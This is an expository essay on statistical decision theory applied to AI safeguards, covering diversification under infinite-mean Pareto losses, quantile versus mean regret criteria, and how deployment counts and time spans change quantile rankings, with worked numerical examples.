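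*Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (2024) extends the result by showing that the more evenly the exposure is spread, the worse the distribution becomes. Chen and colleagues also prove that no such dominance is possible when the means are finite, unless the losses are always equal. Vincent (2025) explains in *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* that, with finite means, splitting leaves the mean unchanged and makes the loss less variable.

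Real safeguards don't have identical loss distributions. Vincent covers independent Pareto losses whose minimums and indices differ, with every index at or below 1. Dividing the deployments is then worse at every loss threshold than picking one safeguard at random, with probabilities equal to the shares, and using it everywhere. Using a particular safeguard everywhere doesn't necessarily beat the split, but it does if that safeguard dominates the others.

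Before applying these theorems, a company would have to check how its safeguards' failures are related, because the same new attack may get past both. One version of Chen and colleagues' theorem allows a shared trigger, but it still requires the sizes of the resulting losses to be independent or negatively dependent. If the two losses are always equal, splitting makes no difference. Chen and Wang report that, between these extremes, the penalty for splitting persists under one form of positive dependence, the Clayton copula.

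The theorems also assume that harm is proportional to the share of deployments affected. Leaked attack code might do the same damage whether it came from half of the users or all of them, which would make splitting even less attractive. But if half of a country's hospitals fail, the other half can take their patients. A failure of all of them may therefore do far more than twice the harm, which would be a reason to split.

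A cap on harm makes the means finite, so full dominance disappears. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, for any fixed quantile level and fixed shares, concentrating on one loss still gives a lower quantile than splitting if the cap is high enough. For two independent Pareto losses with an index of 0.5, each capped at one million, the mean is 1,999 with either a single safeguard or an even split, so it does not rank them. The 90% quantile is lower with a single safeguard, at 100 compared with 199.5. But the probability of harm above 600,000 is 0.13% with a single safeguard and less than 1 in 200,000 with the split, because both safeguards would have to fail badly at once.

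## Quantiles across evaluation samples: the criteria of Manski and Tetenov

Dominance eliminates some decision rules but usually leaves several. Minimax, minimax regret and the Bayesian approach choose among the rest by comparing mean losses. Manski and Tetenov give each a counterpart that compares quantiles instead.

Let V(s, rule) be the (1 - lambda) quantile of the rule's loss across the evaluation samples in state s, so the 95% quantile if lambda is 0.05. Under quantile minimax, the company chooses the rule that minimizes

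the largest V(s, rule) over all states s

Under quantile minimax regret, it chooses the rule that minimizes

the largest [V(s, rule) - loss of the best safeguard in s] over all states s

The Bayesian approach has two counterparts, which can disagree with each other.

Manski had already suggested in 1988 that people might rank actions by a quantile of utility, in a setting without sample data. A quantile exists even when the mean is infinite. The ranking depends only on the order of the outcomes, not on how far apart they are, and a decision maker expresses caution by choosing the quantile level lambda rather than the shape of a utility function. Writers on finance are similarly interested in low quantiles of earnings, which they call value at risk.

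Statisticians have also adopted the idea. Ma, Verchand and Samworth (2024), in *High-probability minimax lower bounds*, introduced the "minimax quantile" to prove limits that no procedure can beat. It is the smallest worst-state quantile of loss that any procedure can guarantee. *Minimax Quantile Bounds via Information Measures* (2026) uses a closely related quantity that is easier to interpret, the smallest loss threshold for which some estimator keeps the probability of a larger loss to at most lambda in every state.

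In the treatment problem that Manski and Tetenov analyze, L is already an average over patients, so the quantile covers only randomness in the evaluation. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2026), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, discuss this approach alongside several other ways of bringing quantiles into Wald's framework and say they have no strong opinion about which is best in general. Their own criterion takes a single quantile over the combined randomness in the evaluation and the outcomes.

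### Choosing between two safeguards

When a rule picks one of two safeguards, quantile regret has a simple form. In any state, let g be the gap between the two losses and e the rule's error probability. In a share 1 - e of samples, the rule picks the better safeguard and regret is zero. In the rest, it picks the worse one and regret is g. Therefore

mean regret = g × e

quantile regret = g if e ≥ lambda, and 0 if e < lambda

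(This uses the quantile of welfare. Using the quantile of loss makes a difference only if e equals lambda exactly.)

Mean regret rises in proportion to the error probability, whereas quantile regret stays at zero until the error probability reaches lambda and then jumps to the whole gap. This can make the choice of rule very sensitive to lambda. In the earlier example with the filter and vetting, the two-breach rule wrongly deploys a weak filter in 11.2% of samples, with a regret of 70, and wrongly rejects a sound one in 7.8%, with a regret of 10. Its largest quantile regret is therefore 70 if lambda is 0.11 but zero if lambda is 0.12. The one-breach rule has a largest quantile regret of 10 in both cases, so the company would switch from the one-breach rule to the two-breach rule if lambda rose from 0.11 to 0.12.

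### An example with a catastrophic state

Suppose the company now has to choose between two other safeguards, A and B, and there are two possible states. With A, the average loss over deployments is $10 million in both states. With B, it is $4 million in state 1 and $1 billion in state 2. (These losses are invented.) B's evaluation score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3.6 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The company adopts B if the score is above some cut-off and otherwise keeps A.

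It needs to consider only cut-off rules. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result about hypothesis tests, any rule with a lower error probability than a cut-off rule in one state has a higher one in the other.

| Rule | Error in state 1 (keeps A) | Error in state 2 (adopts B) | Largest mean regret | Largest quantile regret, lambda 0.05 | Largest quantile regret, lambda 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
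| Always B | 0% | 100% | 990 | 990 | 990 |
| Cut-off 1.75 | 3.2% | 4.0% | 39.7 | 0 | 990 |
| Cut-off 2.954 | 25.9% | 0.16% | 1.55 | 6 | 6 |
| Cut-off 3.09 | 30.5% | 0.10% | 1.83 | 6 | 6 |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Keeping A by mistake gives a regret of 6, and adopting B by mistake gives a regret of 990. A company that uses mean regret therefore accepts keeping A by mistake often in order to adopt B by mistake rarely. Its best cut-off is about 2.95, where the mean regret is the same in both states.

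At a lambda of 0.05, the company needs both error probabilities to be below 5%. Every cut-off between about 1.645 and 1.955 meets this condition and has zero quantile regret, the best possible score. So the company would choose a cut-off of 1.75 over one of 3.09, although it would then adopt the catastrophic safeguard 40 times as often.

The size of the catastrophe does not affect this choice. If B's loss in state 2 were 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the cut-off of 1.75 would still have zero quantile regret, but its mean regret in that state would rise from 39.7 to about 40,000. Under mean regret, the company would raise its cut-off from 2.95 to about 4.43, and would then mistakenly reject B in about 80% of the samples from state 1.

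The quantile can therefore leave out a catastrophe that the mean includes, even if the loss from B has an infinite mean in state 2. Mean regret would then be infinite for every cut-off, as it was for the filter, but at a lambda of 0.05 a cut-off of 1.75 would still have zero quantile regret.

With a smaller lambda, the quantile takes this catastrophe into account again. At a lambda of 0.01, the 4.0% error probability is above the threshold, so the cut-off of 1.75 has a quantile regret of 990. But the quantile then fails to distinguish among the cautious rules. Every cut-off above about 2.33 has a largest quantile regret of 6, and so does always keeping A. The mean does distinguish them, with 1.55 for the best cut-off and 6 for always keeping A. A lambda of 0.01 would also leave out any catastrophe that the company lets through in 0.9% of samples.

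Manski's own criticism of hypothesis tests also applies to quantile regret. In *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, Manski (2026) objects that the tests don't account for how much patients lose when the doctor picks the worse treatment, and argues that an error probability should be less acceptable when more is at stake. He recommends judging trials by their largest mean regret. In one melanoma trial, the investigators considered a difference of 5 percentage points in survival meaningful and accepted a 17% chance of missing it. Multiplying the two, Manski gets an acceptable regret of 0.0085. With a difference of 50 points, the same error probability would give a mean regret ten times as large, but quantile regret at a lambda of 0.2 would be zero in both cases.

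Other researchers make the opposite complaint, that the mean hides large losses. Ma and colleagues warn that reducing a random loss to its expectation may discard a lot of information about its tail. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) cites the observation that criteria based on expectations "may mask rare, large losses". *Minimax Quantile Lower Bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making with Privacy* (2026) explains that the worst-case mean does not distinguish algorithms with similar expected losses but very different tails.

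The example with A and B supports this complaint too. A cut-off of 2.51 adopts B in 0.6% of the samples from state 2, so its largest mean regret is about 6, the same as for always keeping A. But the cut-off rule has a small chance of losing an extra 990, while always keeping A never loses more than an extra 6. At a lambda of 0.005, their largest quantile regrets are 990 and 6. So the mean includes the catastrophic loss but doesn't show whether the regret comes from a rare large loss or a frequent small one. A quantile can show this, but only if the probability of the large loss is at least lambda.

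### Two Bayesian versions

A Bayesian who uses means can use expected loss to choose a safeguard in three ways. She can find the mean loss in each state and average over the states, or average once over all combinations of state and sample. She can also wait for the score, update her probabilities and pick the safeguard with the lower expected loss. All three lead to the same decisions because the overall average is a sum of contributions from the possible scores, so minimizing each contribution separately minimizes the sum.

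Averaging quantiles across states, unlike averaging means, doesn't generally give the overall quantile. One of Manski and Tetenov's two Bayesian criteria takes the quantile of loss across samples in each state, then averages these quantiles over the states using the prior. The other takes one quantile of loss across states and samples together. A third approach is to wait for the evaluation score and pick the safeguard whose loss has the lower quantile under the updated probabilities. Manski and Tetenov point out that this generally differs from both of their criteria. They leave it aside because they don't know whether it corresponds to a sensible way of ranking rules before the data arrive.

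The example shows that the answers can differ widely. The table gives the best cut-offs at a lambda of 0.05 for two prior probabilities of state 2, the state in which B is catastrophic.

| Criterion | State 2 has probability 4% | State 2 has probability 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss, calculated in any of the three ways | 2.34 | 2.61 |
| Average of the quantiles in each state | 1.645 to 1.955 | 1.645 to 1.955 |
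| One quantile across states and samples | Anything up to 1.29, or always B | Anything from 0 up, or always A |
| Quantile after seeing the score | 1.74 | 2.01 |

When the company averages the quantiles, the prior has no effect here, because cut-offs in that range have the lowest possible quantile in both states.

The single quantile across states and samples gives stranger results. If state 2 has a probability of 4%, always adopting B leads to a loss of 4 with probability 96%, so the 95% quantile is 4, the lowest possible. The company could therefore adopt B without running any tests, because all of state 2 falls within the 5% it has chosen to ignore. A score of -1 would make it 99.9% sure that B is catastrophic, but a rule that adopts B anyway would still be among the best by this criterion. If state 2 has a probability of 10%, the 95% quantile is at least 10 whatever the company does,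 and exactly 10 for every cut-off from 0 upwards, even though a cut-off of 0 adopts the catastrophic safeguard half the time in state 2.

Choosing after seeing the score avoids ignoring strong evidence. With a 4% prior, the company adopts B only if the probability of state 2 given the score is at most 5%, which requires a score of at least 1.74. But this cut-off is also the same whether B would lose 1,000 or 1,000,000 in state 2. The cut-off based on means is higher because B loses 990 more than A in state 2, which justifies rejecting B unless the probability of that state is below about 0.6%.

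### Minimax without ignoring the data

As with the filter and vetting, Wald's minimax criterion selects a rule that ignores the data, because any rule that sometimes adopts B has a mean loss above 10 in state 2. Manski and Tetenov suggest that the quantile version may be more palatable because it doesn't require ignoring the data. At a lambda of 0.05, every cut-off above 1.645 has a 95% quantile of at most 10 in both states, so these cut-offs tie with always keeping A.

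At least at the 95% quantile, the company has a reason to break this tie in favor of using the data. In state 1, the 95% quantile of loss is 4 with a cut-off of 1.75 and 10 if the company always keeps A. In state 2, it is 10 either way.

A rule that uses the data can also do strictly better than always keeping A under quantile minimax, but only if A has its largest loss in a state where B is better. If A lost 12 in state 1 instead of 10, always keeping A would have a largest 95% quantile of 12, compared with 10 for a rule with a cut-off of 1.75. However, Wald's criterion would then also lead to a rule that uses the data, with a cut-off of about 4.28 and a largest mean loss of about 10.01. The argument for ignoring the data requires a state in which A has its largest loss and B's loss is even larger. If there is such a state, a rule that uses the company's test results can do as well as always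 keeping A under quantile minimax, but no better.

### When quantile regret can be zero

The largest mean regret is zero only if the company never picks the worse safeguard in any state, which is almost never possible, but the largest quantile regret is zero whenever the probability of picking the worse safeguard is below lambda in every state.

If lambda is above one half, choosing a safeguard by coin toss gives zero quantile regret whatever the losses are, because the coin picks the worse safeguard only half the time in every state. In the example, its mean regret in state 2 is 495. Nobody concerned with safety would choose such a large lambda, but this extreme case shows that a rule can have zero quantile regret without being any good.

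For smaller values of lambda, the company needs informative tests. The halfway cut-off of 1.8 has an error probability of 3.6% in both states, and no cut-off makes both probabilities smaller. The smallest lambda that allows zero quantile regret is therefore about 0.036. If the score is an average of independent test results, running 67% more tests would reduce this minimum to 0.01.

Manski and Tetenov prove a general version of this result. It requires a minimum distance between the states in which A is better and those in which B is better. The company estimates the true state from the data, finds the possible state nearest to the estimate and picks the safeguard that is better there. This rule has zero quantile regret if the probability that the estimate misses the true state by at least half the minimum distance is below lambda. When there are finitely many states and the estimate converges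 to the true state, a large enough sample meets this condition.

It won't help if two states produce the same test results, as with the earlier filter that does well against testers but worse against real attackers. A rule would then deploy the filter equally often whether or not it is sound, although deploying it is right only if it is sound. The error probabilities in the two states therefore add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. In *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules*, an early draft that their 2023 paper replaced, Manski and Tetenov (2014) conclude that zero quantile regret is then impossible for any lambda up to one half.

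That draft also gives an example in which randomizing a decision reduces quantile regret to zero. To apply it to safeguards, suppose B either passes or fails a single test. It passes in 4% of samples if it is harmful and in 68% if it is good, so a company that follows the test errs in 4% of samples if B is harmful and in 32% if B is good. At a lambda of 0.3, the 32% error probability is too high for quantile regret to be zero. If the company also adopts B after a randomly chosen quarter of failed tests, the error probabilities become 28% and 24%, and quantile regret is zero.

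With the losses from the A and B example, the randomized rule raises mean regret in the harmful state from about 40 to 277. The company adopts the harmful safeguard seven times as often, and the only benefit is a slightly better chance of adopting the good one. The quantile criterion favors this rule because errors in the harmful state do not increase quantile regret until they reach 30% of samples. For mean welfare, Manski and Tetenov show that randomizing is no better than giving each treatment to a fixed share of the population.

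### A continuous range of states

With two states, a gap separates the case where A is better from the case where B is better. Often there is no such gap. For example, a known treatment might cure 60% of patients, while a new one could cure anywhere from 0 to 100%.

Manski and Tetenov prove that, under some regularity conditions, zero quantile regret is then impossible for any lambda below one half. As the state changes gradually from one in which A is better to one in which B is better, a rule with zero quantile regret would have to go from adopting B with a probability below lambda to adopting it with a probability above 1 - lambda. If this probability changes continuously, it must pass through one half. Near that point there are states in which one safeguard is strictly better and the rule picks the wrong one about half the time.

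The regret near that point may be small, because the two safeguards may be almost equally good there. But a cut-off whose largest quantile regret is zero in the two-state example can have a large one over a continuous range of states. Suppose B's true mean score can be anything from 0 to 3.6, and B's loss falls by a constant percentage per point, from 1,000 at a score of 0 to 4 at a score of 3.6. A's loss is still 10. At a lambda of 0.05, a cut-off of 1.75 then has a largest quantile regret of about 841.

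The state with a loss of 1,000 still contributes nothing, because the error probability there is only 4.0%. The 841 comes from a slightly milder state, in which B's loss is 851, its true mean score is about 0.1 and the error probability reaches 5%. The company therefore notices the danger only because a slightly smaller catastrophe is possible and looks slightly better in tests. If B could only work or fail disastrously, with nothing in between, the company would get no such warning.

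In this version of the example, the quantile criterion is more cautious than the mean. The smallest achievable value of the largest quantile regret is 6, which the company gets by always keeping A or by using any cut-off above about 4.34. Mean minimax regret gives a cut-off of about 3.46, where the largest mean regret is about 2.7. A quantile criterion can therefore make the company either reckless or timid, depending on which states are on the company's list.

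### How many tests are enough

Zero quantile regret is often unattainable, so the 2014 draft also considers near-optimal rules, whose quantile regret is at most some tolerance in every state. Any rule meets this condition in states where the two treatments differ by less than the tolerance, because regret can't exceed that difference. In all other states, the error probability has to be below lambda.

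Manski and Tetenov take their numbers from research on an ointment that prevents infections after minor surgery. They set the tolerance to 0.05 because 5 percentage points was the smallest difference that mattered to doctors, and lambda to 0.2 because medical trials conventionally accept a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. The rule is to choose whichever treatment has the higher success rate in the trial. Three methods of calculating the sample size for each of the two treatment groups give very different results.

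| Method | What it uses | Patients per group, lambda 0.2 | Patients per group, lambda 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev's inequality | A limit on the variance | 4,000 | 80,000 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | Outcomes between 0 and 1 | 2,397 | 4,794 |
| Exact calculation | Outcomes of exactly 0 or 1 | 161 | About 1,100 |

(The figures for a lambda of 0.2 are from the draft. For a lambda of 0.01, the first two come from its formulas and the third is an approximation.)

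The first two methods use the same argument. If the treatments differ by at least 5 points, the rule can pick the worse one only if at least one group's observed success rate is off by 2.5 points or more. Chebyshev's inequality limits the probability of an error that large using only the variance, which is at most 1/4 for outcomes between 0 and 1. With n patients in each group and a tolerance of t, the probability of picking the worse treatment is at most 2/(n·t²), which is 0.2 when t is 0.05 and n is 4,000. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 4·exp(-n·t²/2), which falls much faster as n grows.

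Both inequalities are very conservative, because an error of 2.5 points in one group's observed success rate rarely reverses the ranking. With 161 patients per group, the difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If the true difference is 5 points, the observed difference is zero or has the wrong sign in about 20% of samples, which is enough to satisfy the criterion.

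The same tolerance requires fewer patients if it applies to mean regret. Manski and Tetenov (2015), in *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules*, give a formula under which 74 patients per group are enough, and more than necessary, to keep mean regret at or below 0.05, using only the fact that outcomes lie between 0 and 1. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) reports a calculation for yes-or-no outcomes with 145 patients per group. The mean regret of choosing the treatment with the higher success rate in the trial was at most about 0.01, reached when the treatments differed by about 3 percentage points and the error probability was about 35%. It was smaller for tiny differences, where errors matter little, and for large ones, where errors are rare. At a lambda of 0.2, quantile regret with the same number of patients is higher, at about 0.05, because it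 equals the whole gap between the treatments whenever the error probability is 20% or more.

These sample sizes are valid only if outcomes can't be very large. A company could use them to compare how often two safeguards fail, since each test ends in either success or failure. To compare average harm, it would need an upper limit on the harm from a single case to use Hoeffding's inequality, or at least a limit on the variance to use Chebyshev's. If harms follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or below, their variance is infinite even when their mean is finite, so none of the three methods gives a sample size.

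## Quantiles across deployment outcomes

Manski and Tetenov average the harm from deployment before they take a quantile, so their quantile reflects chance variation in test results. A company may worry more about chance variation in harm after release and want to know, for example, what level of harm it has a 99% chance of staying below. That level is a quantile of a different distribution, and using it can reverse the ranking of two safeguards.

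### Means in stages, quantiles all at once

When the filter is weak, a company following the two-breach rule uses vetting in 88.8% of evaluation samples and loses $30 million. In the other 11.2% it deploys the filter, which costs $10 million in 99 years out of 100 and $9,010 million in the remaining one.

The mean loss is 37.8 whether the company averages in stages, first over the filter's good and bad years and then over the samples, or averages once over all three possible losses. This is the law of iterated expectations:

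E[loss] = E[ E[loss | sample] ]

Guggenberger and colleagues point out that quantiles have no equivalent law. The four quantile criteria they discuss all give different results for the two-breach rule at the 99.5% level.

| What the company calculates | Result ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Mean over deployment, then quantile over samples | 100 |
| Quantile over deployment, then mean over samples | about 1,030 |
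| Quantile over deployment, then quantile over samples | 9,010 |
| One quantile over samples and deployment together | 30 |

The first row is Manski and Tetenov's criterion, which never gives a figure above 100, however small lambda is. In the second and third rows, the company first takes the filter's own 99.5% quantile, which is 9,010 because the terrible year has a 1% chance. The last row is the criterion that Guggenberger and colleagues prefer for their problem. There, the terrible year happens only if the testers also drew a misleading sample. The probability of both is about 0.11%, which is too small to affect the 99.5% quantile, but at the 99.9% level the figure would rise from 30 to 9,010.

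Guggenberger and colleagues find this last criterion natural for someone who acts once. Their example is a traveler who reads some ratings, books one of two hotels and stays there once. The traveler can be unlucky in the ratings or in the stay, and experiences only the combined result. A company that releases one model for one year is in a similar position.

### Halving the frequency or capping the severity

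The following example shows which kind of safeguard does better on an outcome quantile. It assumes the company already knows how its safeguards behave, so it sets the evaluation aside. Without a safeguard, harm occurs in 10% of deployments, and its size follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of 1. Safeguard F halves the frequency to 5% without changing the size distribution. Safeguard T leaves the frequency at 10% but caps the harm from any one deployment at 100. F might be a better filter, and T an automatic shutdown that limits how far an incident can spread.

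With a tail index of a, the mean harm per deployment is

F: 0.05 × a/(a - 1)

T: 0.10 × [1 + (1 - 100^(1-a))/(a - 1)]

For x ≥ 1, the chance that harm exceeds x is 0.05 · x^(-a) with F. With T, it is 0.10 · x^(-a) below the cap and zero at or above it. Setting each chance to 1% and solving for x gives 99% quantiles of 5^(1/a) for F and 10^(1/a) for T.

| Harm per deployment | F (half the frequency) | T (cap at 100) |
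|---|---|---|
| Mean, index 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Mean, index 1.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 99% quantile, index 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| 99% quantile, index 1.1 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 99.9% quantile, index 1.1 | 35 | 66 |
| 99.99% quantile, index 1.1 | 284 | 100 |

By the mean criterion, T becomes better than F when the tail index falls below about 1.125, because removing harm above 100 then lowers the mean more than preventing half of all incidents. The 99% quantile is lower under F at both indices. It would still be lower at an index of 0.8, at 7.5 under F and 17.8 under T, although the mean would then be infinite under F and finite under T.

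T's cap on harm does not affect its 99% quantile. Lowering the cap from 100 to 9 would reduce T's mean at an index of 1.1 to 0.30, a little over half of F's, but would leave its 99% quantile at 8.1. The two exceedance curves cross at 100. Harm is less likely under F than under T to exceed any given level below 100, but only under F can it exceed 100. With an index of 1.1, it does so in about 0.03% of deployments, so T has the lower quantile only above about the 99.97% level.

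The two kinds of quantile criterion can therefore differ on which safeguard a good evaluation should pick. At an index of 1.1, choosing F is the error under Manski and Tetenov's criterion for any lambda, because that criterion starts from the means. If the company instead looks at the 99% quantile of harm per deployment, the error is choosing T. More testing can't remove this difference, because it would remain even if the company knew the true state.

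### From one deployment to a thousand

Suppose the company makes 1,000 independent deployments and cares about the total harm. Means add up, so at an index of 1.1 the mean totals are about 550 for F and 469 for T, and the ranking stays the same. Quantiles are not additive, as *A Smoothed GMM for Dynamic Quantile Preferences Estimation* (2026) notes, so the company has to work out the distribution of the total to find its quantiles.

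For F, a lower limit comes from the largest single harm. If one deployment exceeds x with probability p, the chance that at least one of n deployments does is

1 - (1 - p)^n

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same formula for the riskiest of n queries to a language model. With 1,000 deployments, the formula gives a 1% chance when p is about 0.001%. The 99% quantile of the largest harm is therefore the 99.999% quantile of a single harm, which is about 2,300 for F. The total harm is at least as large as the largest harm, so its 99% quantile is also at least about 2,300.

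The other 999 deployments add little to the total. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) estimates a high quantile of a sum of heavy-tailed losses by taking the same quantile of the largest loss and adding the expected total of the other losses, given that none of them is larger. For F this adds about 300, for an estimate of 2,600. The method also works when the mean is infinite, because the correction only averages over losses up to the size of the largest.

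T needs a different approximation because no single deployment can dominate its total. The total has a mean of 469 and a standard deviation of about 117, so a normal distribution puts its 99% quantile at about 740. Allowing for the skew in the harms raises this to about 790. Increasing the number of deployments therefore reverses the ranking. The 99% quantile favors F by 4.3 to 8.1 for one deployment and T by a wide margin for a thousand.

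The ranking reverses quite early. F still has the lower quantile with ten deployments, about 36 against 69, but the higher one with a hundred, about 300 against less than 200. Adding up more deployments amounts to looking further out in the tail of each distribution. If the deployments are independent and the means are finite, the average harm per deployment converges to its mean as deployments increase, so the quantile ranking eventually matches the mean ranking. At an index of 1.5 this favors F, whose quantile is still slightly lower at 1,000 deployments, roughly 440 against 460, and much lower at a million.

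Independence matters as much as the number of deployments. If a single flaw caused the same harm in all 1,000 deployments at once, the total harm and its 99% quantile would each be 1,000 times those for one deployment. F would again have the lower quantile, at 4,300 against 8,100. A company that doesn't know how far its deployments fail together therefore doesn't know which safeguard has the lower 99% quantile of total harm.

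For a language model, the natural unit might be a query, a user, a customer's installation or everything the model does in a year. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) matches the quantile level to the number of queries. The 99th percentile of risk across queries might indicate what to expect in 100 queries, and the 99.99th what to expect in 10,000. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. Ten billion prompts would include about a hundred such failures, yet a company looking at quantiles across prompts would see nothing wrong at any level up to 99.999999%.

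### The time span

Lengthening the period over which losses are counted can raise a quantile in the same way. Suppose a disaster has a 3% chance of occurring in each of two years, independently. The 95% quantile of loss is zero in each year, but the chance of at least one disaster over the two years is 5.9%, so the 95% quantile for the whole period includes a disaster. A regulator who approves a model only if its 95% quantile of loss is zero would therefore approve this one in each annual review but reject it in a single review covering both years.

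To keep to 95% over the two years, the company would need a stricter level in the second year, roughly the 98% quantile. The first year uses up 3 points of the 5% tolerance, which leaves room for a chance of only about 2.1% in the second. *Quantile Markov Decision Process* (2017) treats the general problem of choosing actions over several stages to optimize a quantile of the total. Critics had objected that this objective is inconsistent over time. The paper confirms this for a fixed level, so the planner has to change the level from stage to stage.

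Some economists avoid the inconsistency by changing the objective. In the saving model in *Smoothed GMM for quantile models* (2017), a consumer in each period takes the quantile of the current payoff plus the discounted value of the future. Plans made this way stay consistent. But if the company in the example used this method, it would assign the two years a loss of zero despite the 5.9% chance of a disaster, giving up its 95% guarantee over the full two years.

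European insurance law specifies what its quantile applies to. A directive article, reproduced in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, sets an insurer's required capital at the 99.5% value at risk of its own funds over one year. The calculation covers the whole company, including its existing business and the new business it expects to write in the next 12 months. A loss with a 0.5% chance each year has nearly a 5% chance of happening at least once in ten years, so applying the same percentage to a decade would be much stricter. "The 99% quantile of harm" from an AI system is likewise ambiguous unless it specifies whose harm is counted, over how many deployments and for how long.

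### When maximizing the mean hurts the lower tail

With F and T at an index of 1.1, the mean reflects extreme harms that the 99% quantile misses. But the option with the best mean can also make bad outcomes worse. *Quantile-Optimal Treatment Regimes* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of this among rules that use patients' characteristics to decide who gets a treatment.

Each patient has a characteristic X, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome, where higher is better. Wang and colleagues suggest thinking of the outcome as a cancer patient's survival time. Treatment changes a patient's expected outcome by 3 - 5X, so it helps on average when X is below 0.6. It also raises the outcome's standard deviation from 1 to 2 + 2X.

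| Who gets the treatment | Mean | 25% quantile | 10% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| X up to 0.2 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.33 |
| X up to 0.5 | 2.37 | 1.14 | 0.20 |
| X up to 0.6 | 2.40 | 1.10 | -0.03 |
| Everybody | 2.00 | -0.02 | -2.29 |

Treating everyone with X up to 0.6 gives the highest mean but a lower 10% quantile than treating nobody. Much of the drop in the quantile comes from patients with X between 0.5 and 0.6, who gain only 0.25 on average from treatment while their standard deviation rises from 1 to more than 3. Leaving them untreated lowers the population mean by 0.03 and raises the 10% quantile from -0.03 to 0.20.

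This is a strong argument for looking at more than the mean, and it holds without a heavy tail, since the random errors are normal. Wang and colleagues describe the lower tail as the weaker patients, but a fall in the 10% quantile doesn't show that any particular weak patient is worse off, because the people in the bottom tenth may not be the same ones with and without treatment. In a large population, the planner can also be nearly certain what the 10% quantile will be, so using it is less a way of handling risk than of deciding how much weight to give to people who do badly.

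An AI developer faces a similar choice when a safeguard works well for most users and badly for a few. *SHARP* (2026), a study of social harm in language models' answers, reports that models with similar average harm differed markedly in the worst 5% of prompts.

Later medical work combines the quantile with the mean. Lei and Qu (2026), in *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, optimize a quantile of the benefit to patients over two rounds of treatment, which protects patients who respond poorly. They object that earlier quantile methods judged treatments by benefit alone, so an aggressive treatment can look good even if its side effects are severe. One version of their method therefore also limits the average burden of each side effect, by default to 85% of its level under the treatments that doctors actually chose.

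### When the tests make no difference

So far we have assumed that the company knows how each safeguard behaves. Outcome quantiles pose a more basic difficulty when the company has to learn this from tests. Guggenberger and colleagues look for minimax regret rules when outcomes lie between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Regret is the outcome quantile of the better option minus the outcome quantile under the rule. The second quantile accounts for chance in both the tests and the outcomes. They consider three ways of testing.

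The company can test each safeguard a fixed number of times or assign a safeguard to each test at random. Under either design, for any quantile level strictly between 0 and 1, every decision rule has a maximum regret of 1, the highest possible value. Every rule is therefore optimal under the minimax-regret criterion, including tossing a coin, always choosing A and carefully comparing thousands of tests.

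In the third case, the company knows the relevant quantile q of outcomes under its old safeguard and tests only the new one. Keeping the old safeguard can lose at most 1 - q, because the new one's quantile could be 1, and switching can lose at most q. When q is above one half, the only minimax regret rule is to keep the old safeguard whatever the tests find. When q is below one half, always switching is optimal, though Guggenberger and colleagues could not rule out other optimal rules. When q is exactly one half, every rule is optimal. So there is always an optimal rule that ignores the test results.

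By contrast, the economist Jörg Stoye showed earlier that, for mean outcomes, a minimax regret rule must choose the option with more successes if each test ends in success or failure and the company tests both options equally often.

The difference arises because a quantile can jump after a tiny change in probability. In an example from Guggenberger and colleagues, one option gives an outcome of 0 with probability 0.985 and 1 otherwise, while the other always gives 0. A decision maker who tosses a coin to choose between them gets 0 with probability 0.9925. The first option and the coin toss have almost identical distributions, with means of 0.015 and 0.0075. But their 99% quantiles are 1 and 0, because 0.985 is below 0.99 and 0.9925 is above it.

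That example concerns rare good outcomes. For rare catastrophes, suppose A causes a catastrophe in 0.9% of deployments and B in 1.2%, and the company uses the 99% quantile of loss. It tests each safeguard 100 times, picks the one with fewer catastrophes and tosses a coin if they tie. It then picks B in about 42% of samples, so the overall chance of a catastrophe is 1.03%. If it always picked A, the 99% quantile of loss would be no harm, but under this rule it is a catastrophe. Regret is therefore as large as it can be, even though the rule raises the chance of a catastrophe by only 0.13 percentage points compared with always picking A.

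With more tests, the company could tell 0.9% from 1.2%, but its remaining errors would still push the total over the threshold in another possible state closer to 1%. Manski and Tetenov's criterion avoids this problem because it averages over outcomes before taking the quantile. In their ointment example, a large enough sample of patients reduces the largest quantile regret to any chosen tolerance.

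Some restrictions on the states do not change the result. Guggenberger and colleagues show that every rule is still optimal in the first two designs if outcomes can only be 0 or 1. They also show that the result holds in all three designs if outcomes must have continuous distributions, because such distributions can come as close as one likes to a jump. Removing the upper limit on outcomes makes the largest regret infinite for every rule in the first two designs, so the rules tie again.

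Testing can reduce the largest quantile regret if the possible catastrophe rates are kept away from 1%, where the 99% quantile jumps. Suppose the company can rule out rates between 0.5% and 2% for either safeguard. If both rates are below 0.5% or both are above 2%, the choice doesn't affect the 99% quantile. If one is below 0.5% and the other is above 2%, the company can again test each safeguard 100 times and pick the one with fewer catastrophes. The overall chance of a catastrophe is then at most about 0.8%, so the largest quantile regret is zero, compared with 1 if the company always chooses A.

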